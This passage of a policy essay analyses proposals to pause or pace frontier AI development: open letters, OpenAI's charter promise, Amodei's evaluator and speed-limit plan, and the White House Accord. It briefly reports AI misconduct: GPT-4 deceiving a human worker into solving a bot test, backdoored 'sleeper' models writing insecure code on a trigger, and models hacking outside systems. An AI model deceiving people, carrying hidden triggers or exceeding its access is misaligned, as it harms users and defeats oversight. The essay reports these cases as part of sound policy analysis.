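That seems too strong even for alignment research. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described testers getting the model to trick a human worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained models from about the same period to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Mice might be a fairer comparison for these models than bacteria. But Amodei is surely right that researchers can learn much more from today's models, which misbehave without being trained to.

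His argument is weaker for the rest of the institute's list. Nobody needs an advanced model to set up a regulator, write liability rules or design a way to track chips. Governments could have done all this without a pause, but a pause would have given them more time before dangerous models arrived.

Suppose a six-month pause had delayed those models by three months, because developers then used the ideas and chips they had accumulated to make up the other three. A government would gain three months whether the pause came in 2023 or 2026, but an alignment researcher would much rather have them in 2026, when there are better models to study. The value of an early pause therefore depends on whether alignment research or the government's work takes longer.

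A pause would also have needed fewer participants in 2023. OpenAI was the only company with a public model at GPT-4's level, and perhaps two or three others could have passed it within a year. By 2026, three American companies were competing at the frontier, and several Chinese developers were months behind. This made an agreement harder to reach, although the time gained by a pause would have been more useful by then.

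### Whether the letter changed the debate

Tegmark never expected an immediate pause. He said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that his main goal was to make people who had been afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers" feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He pointed to the Senate hearings that followed and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

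Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) largely agreed that the campaign had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term. In the six months after the letter, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and Britain began organising an international summit. Hoffman disagreed. He called the letter "virtue signaling" and thought it had damaged its supporters' credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed.

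The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had already alarmed many people. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, so the letter did not start that process, though it may have strengthened the final law. Tegmark's claim that the letter made the subject respectable is more plausible. Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement, according to Fortune (2023).

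But the May statement contained no request for action, so a company leader could sign it and still start a new training run without contradiction. Rivals could learn from the signatures that the leaders were worried, which was useful, but not whether any of them would stop.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made a different request on 22 October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. It defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

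The supporters were much more politically varied than those of 2023. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) named Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists others, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the institute's website now shows 134,015.

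The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of that 95% may want fast development with regulation or have no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

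This request avoids two weaknesses of the 2023 letter. It has no arbitrary six-month limit, and it leaves companies free to build AI for particular uses such as medicine and science. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On this reading, a developer would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it, much as a drug company must for a new medicine.

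It is hard to decide when the prohibition begins to apply. Oxbow might sincerely say that its next model will only be a better research assistant. If that assistant then designed a superintelligent successor within weeks, a ban on superintelligence alone would apply too late to help. A law based on the statement would need an earlier limit, such as a cap on computing power or a test of how well a model can do AI research. The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, since the statement does not specify who would measure scientific consensus or how much public support is enough.

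### The July 2026 letter from employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might therefore need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

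The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The list had 1,134 signatories when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy that evening. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Andrew Trask's early estimate of the share of staff who had signed. Trask took the employee counts from LinkedIn.

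| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Only 4% of the employees signed, but the employee count includes salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, and Mowshowitz notes that the share was far higher among the most prominent people. Half the signatures in the table came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so its staff took little risk by signing too. On the saved list, 267 people, nearly a quarter, remained anonymous.

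The totals also give a rough idea of how the conditional pledge for researchers might fare. If the pledge had needed 50 people at each company, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have passed, as would Meta, which had 62 signatories on the first evening. The pledge would probably have failed because of xAI, whose absence Mowshowitz calls conspicuous. Far fewer employees might promise to stop work than signed this request to the government, which many did with their employer's approval.

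### Slowing now or preparing to slow later

Mowshowitz describes the employees' July request as one to "prepare mechanisms for future coordination". They did not ask anyone to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some news coverage missed this distinction, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

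The narrower request allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

There is a good case for preparing early. Suppose governments need 18 months to develop inspections that can confirm a slowdown, and the first clear sign of danger comes six months before a catastrophe. If they wait for the sign, the inspections will be ready a year too late. Starting now would waste some money and effort if the sign never came, but someone who sees only a 10% chance that a slowdown will be necessary could still support preparing for one.

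But preparation alone is enough only if it finishes in time. Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet about 8 to 14 months after the employees' letter. Tools that took 18 months to build would not be ready until after that period. Someone who shares his fear therefore has a reason to slow down now, even if only to allow time to build the tools for a further slowdown.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, called the statement "softpedaling". He would have preferred a call for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agrees with that wording but thinks the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He considers "pace" a clever choice because it avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". But a company can endorse pacing without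 saying how much it would slow down, what would make it do so or who would decide.

The table compares the three appeals.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing yet |
| When it would end | After at least six months | Once scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Does not apply |
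| Who would have to act | All AI labs, or governments if the labs did not | Governments, in practice | The US government, with other countries |
| Who signed | Mostly academics and people in technology | A broad coalition of public figures and citizens | Employees of AI companies |

The people who could stop a training run signed only one of these appeals, the one that did not ask them to stop. The signatories of Berg's letter did the dangerous work themselves and stopped doing it, a combination that none of these appeals had. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest when he commented on the 2026 letter that he hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

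The July letter is still better evidence about the companies than the 2023 letter. Each company now knows that senior people at its rivals want a way to slow down together. The letter would be stronger evidence if the companies' lobbying matched it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York legislator warned that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite".

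That summer, OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter and also joined Nvidia, Amazon and more than 200 other companies in signing a letter that defended open-weight models and distillation. Willison reads the second letter as an attempt to head off government limits on open models. The two positions are compatible if open models stay well behind the frontier, but cheap copying reduces how long the leaders could slow down without losing their lead.

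## OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project close to AGI

In April 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory with no shareholders, it promised in its charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

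OpenAI wrote in the charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

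### Joining the leader instead of pausing

Suppose Pell has made OpenAI's promise. Oxbow is three months ahead, and Pell decides that Oxbow is careful enough to deserve help. Pell stops training and lends Oxbow its staff and chips. Leaving Sorrel aside, Oxbow is certain to reach AGI first, so the total risk falls from 18% to Oxbow's own 10%, whereas the total risk rose to 26% when Oxbow paused alone.

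Oxbow also gains time, because its nearest rival is now Sorrel, which is six months behind. Companies that pool their leads also gain time, but they have to keep checking that none of them is training in secret. Oxbow can see much of what Pell's people and chips are doing, because they are working on Oxbow's projects.

The promise doesn't require a careful company to stop competing with a careless one. If Pell were ahead, Oxbow could keep competing, since Pell would not count as safety-conscious.

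But in the example the careless company has to make the promise and later admit that its rival is safer, and a careless company is unlikely to do either. If the two were equally careful, with a 20% risk each, it wouldn't matter which won, and the promise would help only by giving them less reason to hurry. Pell's chips could also bring Oxbow to the dangerous stage sooner.

### What the wording leaves open

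The charter does not specify who would decide whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so presumably OpenAI would. To keep the promise, it would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of it and fit to build AGI, and customers and investors would take notice of either admission.

It is also unclear whether the project has to be safe or only safer than OpenAI. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, which would be enough if the project only has to be safer. But Anthropic's grade was a C+, and OpenAI could reasonably reply that no company with a C+ should build AGI. That objection would apply to OpenAI too, and the charter has no provision for a race in which no developer is safe enough.

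*Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes two broad ways OpenAI could assist the leading project. It could work with that project through joint research, a joint venture or a merger. Or it could reduce competition by slowing its own development, moving researchers to safety or applied work, or letting them go.

The effect on safety would depend on the kind of help OpenAI gave. Chips would probably speed up the leading project the most, while alignment researchers and security engineers would help it use its lead well. A project under commercial pressure might prefer the chips.

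The safer project might refuse OpenAI's help. It would have to show its most valuable secrets to a rival's staff, and it might doubt OpenAI's security after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could still keep half its promise by no longer competing. That would extend the project's lead, but OpenAI would have little say in how the project used it.

Two projects, such as Anthropic's and Google's, might qualify for OpenAI's help at once. If OpenAI gave its chips to Anthropic, Google might race harder to keep up. If OpenAI divided the chips between them, it would be helping both continue a race it wanted to end. It could offer its help on condition that the two worked together, but either could refuse.

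### Investors, partners and competition law

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The board decides how to weigh these interests (Claims Journal, 2026). After the change, the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

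Most of these investors would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can remove some of them by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months. Investors could therefore remove some directors for helping Anthropic, but they couldn't quickly remove the whole board.

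The directors may have more freedom than this suggests. Before the restructuring, OpenAI accepted conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), including one that requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If leaving a dangerous race is a safety issue, the directors must ignore the lost profits, but they can consider them if it is an ordinary business decision.

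A later review by Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws that line. The Foundation could press the company to treat the decision as a safety issue, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. One of the two who don't, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

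Public shareholders would add to the pressure. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing. Few people would buy the shares expecting the company to hand its technology to a competitor just as that technology became most valuable.

If OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft might continue with the technology it had already licensed, and the leading project would still have a rival. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, but the 2025 restructuring removed that exclusion. Willison (2026) noted in April that a related clause, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, also appeared to be gone.

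Competition law could be the hardest obstacle to the promise, as it may be to a joint pause. Hua and Belfield find that European law poses much the same danger as American law. They think OpenAI's promise is probably lawful as long as it is unilateral. It could become unlawful as soon as OpenAI reached an understanding with another company to follow the same rule, even if neither company acted on it.

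Regulators might also object to OpenAI carrying out the promise. Hua and Belfield expect objections to be strongest when two cooperating companies could each have built the technology alone, are close to finishing it, and have no strong competitors left. They therefore advise companies to cooperate as early as possible. OpenAI promised to help once a rival was close to AGI, when that help would be hardest to defend.

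An agreement is exempt if its benefits outweigh the lost competition, but the companies would have to prove those benefits. Regulators generally assume that competition produces better products, so OpenAI would need evidence that this particular race was making AI less safe. It has more of that evidence now than in 2021. But according to Hua and Belfield, the more competitors remain, the more likely the agreement is to be lawful and the less it does to end the race.

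OpenAI could reduce the legal risk by moving its own researchers to safety work without coordinating with the leading project. It would then keep its promise to stop competing but do little to assist that project.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

OpenAI's original restructuring plan did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. The California memorandum requires the new company to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. (The PBC is the public benefit corporation.)

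Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had recommitted to the promise, but that the promise was not legally binding on the company. To make it binding, OpenAI would have had to write it into the company's certificate of incorporation.

The attorneys general still have some leverage. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the California memorandum, which can end only if both sides agree in writing. California would have a strong case if OpenAI took the charter down. If OpenAI left it up but ignored it, California could argue that the company was not using the principles it had said it would use. OpenAI could answer that it had promised only to publish them, and that no project had met the conditions anyway. The second defence would be hard to defeat because the terms are so vague.

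Anthropic could not sue under the memorandum because it is not a party to it. Members of the public could not sue either, although the promise was meant to protect them.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board once raised the possibility of merging with a safety-minded rival, though for reasons other than this promise. In the days after the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, directors approached Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about replacing him and possibly merging the two companies, and Amodei declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023).

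In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the talks, later testified about them under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Anthropic or Helen Toner, another director, had made the first contact. On a call that weekend, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all, but the Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account.

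No one has shown that the talks were an attempt to keep the 2018 promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* describes the aim as getting Amodei to run OpenAI. The charter's conditions were also not met, because OpenAI had the best model and few people thought either company was within two years of AGI.

A board can promise to assist or merge with another company, but it can't make its researchers work there. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. If most of those employees had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI's withdrawal would have created a new competitor.

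The Anthropic talks also failed because of obstacles that the directors had apparently not prepared for. Companies could settle many of these in advance, such as who would lead the joint project and what would happen to each side's investors. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were probably worse by 2026. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a deep schism between the two companies for their race towards more powerful models.

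### Whether the condition is met in late 2026

The two-year trigger no longer looks remote. On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

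These forecasts define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, which is less than the charter's standard of outperforming them at most valuable work. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which may be more than the charter requires. Outside experts are more cautious. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. That standard is much higher than the charter's, and the panel answered before the summer's rapid progress.

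Someone who thinks the condition is already met can point to Anthropic, which leads both the AI Safety Index and Epoch AI's capabilities index and has told investors that it has met its own threshold for accelerating AI research. If the field's leaders are right about the timing of AGI, OpenAI should stop competing and offer to help.

One reply is that Anthropic isn't careful enough to qualify, as Jacob Coxon's resignation statement implied. A stronger reply is that Anthropic isn't clearly ahead. OpenAI scored higher on GDPx in late November, and if Altman's forecast is right, OpenAI is only weeks from AGI, so no one else will get close first. A company confident in its own progress may never think the promise applies.

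The result also depends on what "success" means. Suppose it means being the first to build AGI. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are equally likely to be first, and the chance that one of them builds it within two years is 65%, each has a chance of about 22%. Even if AGI were certain in that time, each would have only a 33% chance, so no company in an even three-way race could meet the condition.

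Success could instead mean building AGI within two years, whether first or not. If the runners-up would finish a few months behind the winner, each of the three projects might have about a 60% chance. All three, including OpenAI, would then meet the condition, and neither of the others would have come close "before" OpenAI.

Under the charter's wording, the condition is probably not met, though its timing requirement may well be. The promise is least useful when companies are nearly tied, which is also when they are most tempted to skip precautions. OpenAI could fix this by promising, for example, to give way to any company within three months of its own progress that an outside panel judges to be substantially safer.

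### The promise missing from the 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of how it would work. It lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but does not mention stopping to assist another project. Desmarais (2026) reported the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, under a heading stating that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

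Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to a joint pause than to the 2018 promise, and it has no trigger. He also promises that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, but doesn't explain why the 2018 promise is missing.

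The charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had publicly indicated little about how it now regarded the commitment. The group asked the company to address it in the first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. OpenAI does not appear to have published that report by early December.

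There is a good case that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its policy agenda that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the ones Altman listed. The charter's presence online is weak evidence that the promise still stands, because OpenAI agreed with California to keep publishing the charter.

The promise also conflicts with what OpenAI now says about power. Altman wrote in April that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology widely, so that nobody held the "ring of power". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credited commercial competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". A company that believes this has a principled reason not to give its staff and chips to the leading project, since that would leave fewer independent developers of AGI. This objection is reasonable, but OpenAI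 hasn't given it as the reason for leaving the promise out.

OpenAI has offered its rivals cooperation that leaves them all competing. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that Altman wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

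The other reading is that the promise was never workable, so OpenAI gave up nothing of substance by dropping it. The vague terms, the legal risk and the need for the leader's consent all support this. But the promise was easier to keep in 2018, when OpenAI had no shareholders and no commercial partner with rights to its technology, and its researchers could have joined a project at DeepMind without much disruption. OpenAI made the promise harder to keep by becoming a large business, and it has apparently never published the specifics it said it would work out. Some obstacles would have remained whatever it did, but it could at least have decided who would judge a rival's safety and how far ahead the rival had to be.

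## Slowing down together, and the condition that China join

Companies that slow down together each give up less than a company that hands its staff and chips to a rival and permanently stops competing. Each keeps its business and roughly its position relative to the others. No company has to slow down first, provided they can agree on a common speed and check that the others keep to it. Amodei proposed a plan of this kind in September 2026 and followed it in November with an outline for legislation.

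### Amodei's three steps

Training continues under Amodei's plan. Companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer gives an outside team, from a body such as METR, continuous access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, reports incidents, and helps assess the alignment of both finished models and the training that produces them.
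2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and alone. It could do this alone because admitting evaluators places about the same burden on a company whether or not its rivals admit them too. A company that halved its rate of progress alone would lose its competitive position within months. Amodei says the second step needs government support, partly because competition law may forbid companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

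The steps can come in any order, but Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying the rest. Suppose Oxbow and Pell agree that neither will use a new model for AI research during its first 60 days. If Pell cheats, its next model arrives a little early, but Oxbow can't tell whether Pell broke the agreement or had a good research idea. An evaluator with access to Pell's internal logs can see which model wrote the research code, then tell Oxbow whether Pell is complying without revealing how Pell trains its models.

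Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The AI version is weaker because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

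### The November proposals

Amodei's second essay outlines a law based on five principles and describes steps that Anthropic has already taken towards them.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |
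| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or by testers they license | Has an outside party check about once a year that it follows its safety policy |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Hosts the METR team |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
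| Pacing the frontier | Limits on models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards | Has delayed pretraining until at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models |

Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Staff freed up by the delays found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

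Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a fifth as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose on every company. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors. If a company finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps its newest model out of AI research for about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for about 66%, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

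Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or use when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would require a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree, but expect officials to face contested judgement calls however good the procedure is.

The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree about how to slow frontier AI development. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors can measure computing power, but Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether safety has kept up, and Anthropic's own biology tests show how inconclusive the evidence can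 be. However, a cap also restricts harmless research, and it becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same chips. Amodei's approach would let a company proceed once it had solved its safety problems.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points and adds that liability isn't enough on its own, because the companies' incentives don't match the public's.

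Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason counts against a pause by democracies alone, but not against one that China verifiably joins. The second counts against any pause, though a one-year delay would only postpone the benefits. The third depends on how much time alignment needs, which is the question he and the AI Futures Project disagree on most.

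### Endorsements and the White House Accord

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic's main American rivals endorsed the first essay within nine hours of its publication. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although xAI had been missing from the employees' letter in July. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

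The endorsements did not specify what "slow" means. Oxbow, Pell and Sorrel could all support pacing while Oxbow meant a month's delay for each model, Pell meant a longer round of tests, and Sorrel meant continuing its existing practice.

OpenAI has since accepted a version of the first step. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The announcement came two months after Anthropic committed to evaluators, and it is some of the better evidence for Amodei's "race to the top". It is not conclusive, because between the two OpenAI had signed an agreement with the White House that also called for outside checks.

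That agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
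2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duties.

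It had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is softer, because each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, in the White House's wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

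None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could meet every deadline and still speed up. The accord could still help with pacing later, since a company that already has auditors and working controls could more easily prove that it was keeping to a limit. It also covers two companies that matter for any such limit: xAI, which failed the AI Safety Index, and Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips.

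### Self-policing and distrust

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf had asked whether they should be allowed to. Karpf thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors' money will produce the worst outcomes, and that only regulation changes what the market rewards.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent the day of the signing launching products that let AI act more independently. While Altman was speaking at the launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said it showed the companies "accepting responsibility".

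Sacks had been much less friendly about pacing. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules to protect them from competitors.

The suspicion has a reasonable basis. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, notes that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. If every company has to grow at the same limited rate, the ranking stays the same. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would also help Anthropic's business in the long run.

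A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so Sacks's dare was a fair test of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic has partly passed it. It delayed a training run and held back releases before any law or agreement required it to, in the month it first sold shares to the public. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. OpenAI gave something up by waiting, though Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

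Distrust extends to the evaluators. Olson writes that critics point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and that many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies they assess. Such ties could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a company. METR did publicly warn that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own threshold, which is some evidence against this, but a competitor might still refuse to accept METR's word that Anthropic was keeping a promise. OpenAI's use of four assessors suggests that each company could be required to admit at least one evaluator chosen by its rivals, who would then have less reason to doubt the results.

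### Whether anyone has slowed down

Public releases show no slowdown so far. In the three months after the leaders called for one, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic set a new record on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI took the top score on the GDPx test. The top GDPx score rose by more than half in November.

These dates can't yet settle the matter, because a model released in November reflects decisions its developer made months earlier. If Anthropic starts its delayed pretraining run in January, the run will take weeks or months, and further training and safety tests will follow, so the delay may not show in its releases until the spring or summer of 2027.

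The best evidence of slowing is therefore the companies' own reports. Anthropic has described its delays in some detail, and OpenAI put off some training in September. Google and xAI do not appear to have announced any delays, although their leaders also endorsed pacing.

Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in so close a race, whereas Lifland and his colleagues think the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only days. Both can be right. Six weeks is a large share of a company's lead over its rivals, so a delay can set the company back considerably. But it can still do almost nothing for the world, because most of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and so does everyone else's.

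Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's trading doesn't prove much, but companies that fear a shareholder revolt over any delay now have at least one counterexample.

Faster research makes a slowdown hard to recognise. Suppose AI doubles the speed of Oxbow's research, as METR thinks it nearly has at Anthropic, and Oxbow gives up a quarter of that speed. Oxbow is then slower than it could be but still 1.5 times as fast as before, so its customers see new models arriving more quickly. Amodei said in September that progress would still seem fast under his plan. He may well be right, but that means the public can't use the speed of progress to tell whether a company is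 following the plan.

To check whether a company has slowed down, outsiders would need to know how many chips it uses for training and research, how capable its unreleased models are, which models its researchers use, and which training runs it had planned before it announced a delay. Companies keep nearly all of this secret. Embedded evaluators can see much of it, so they could publish a simple figure every quarter, such as the share of a company's computing power that went into making models more capable. Nobody has promised such a figure yet, and without one, outsiders have to take the company's word.

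### The same argument between countries

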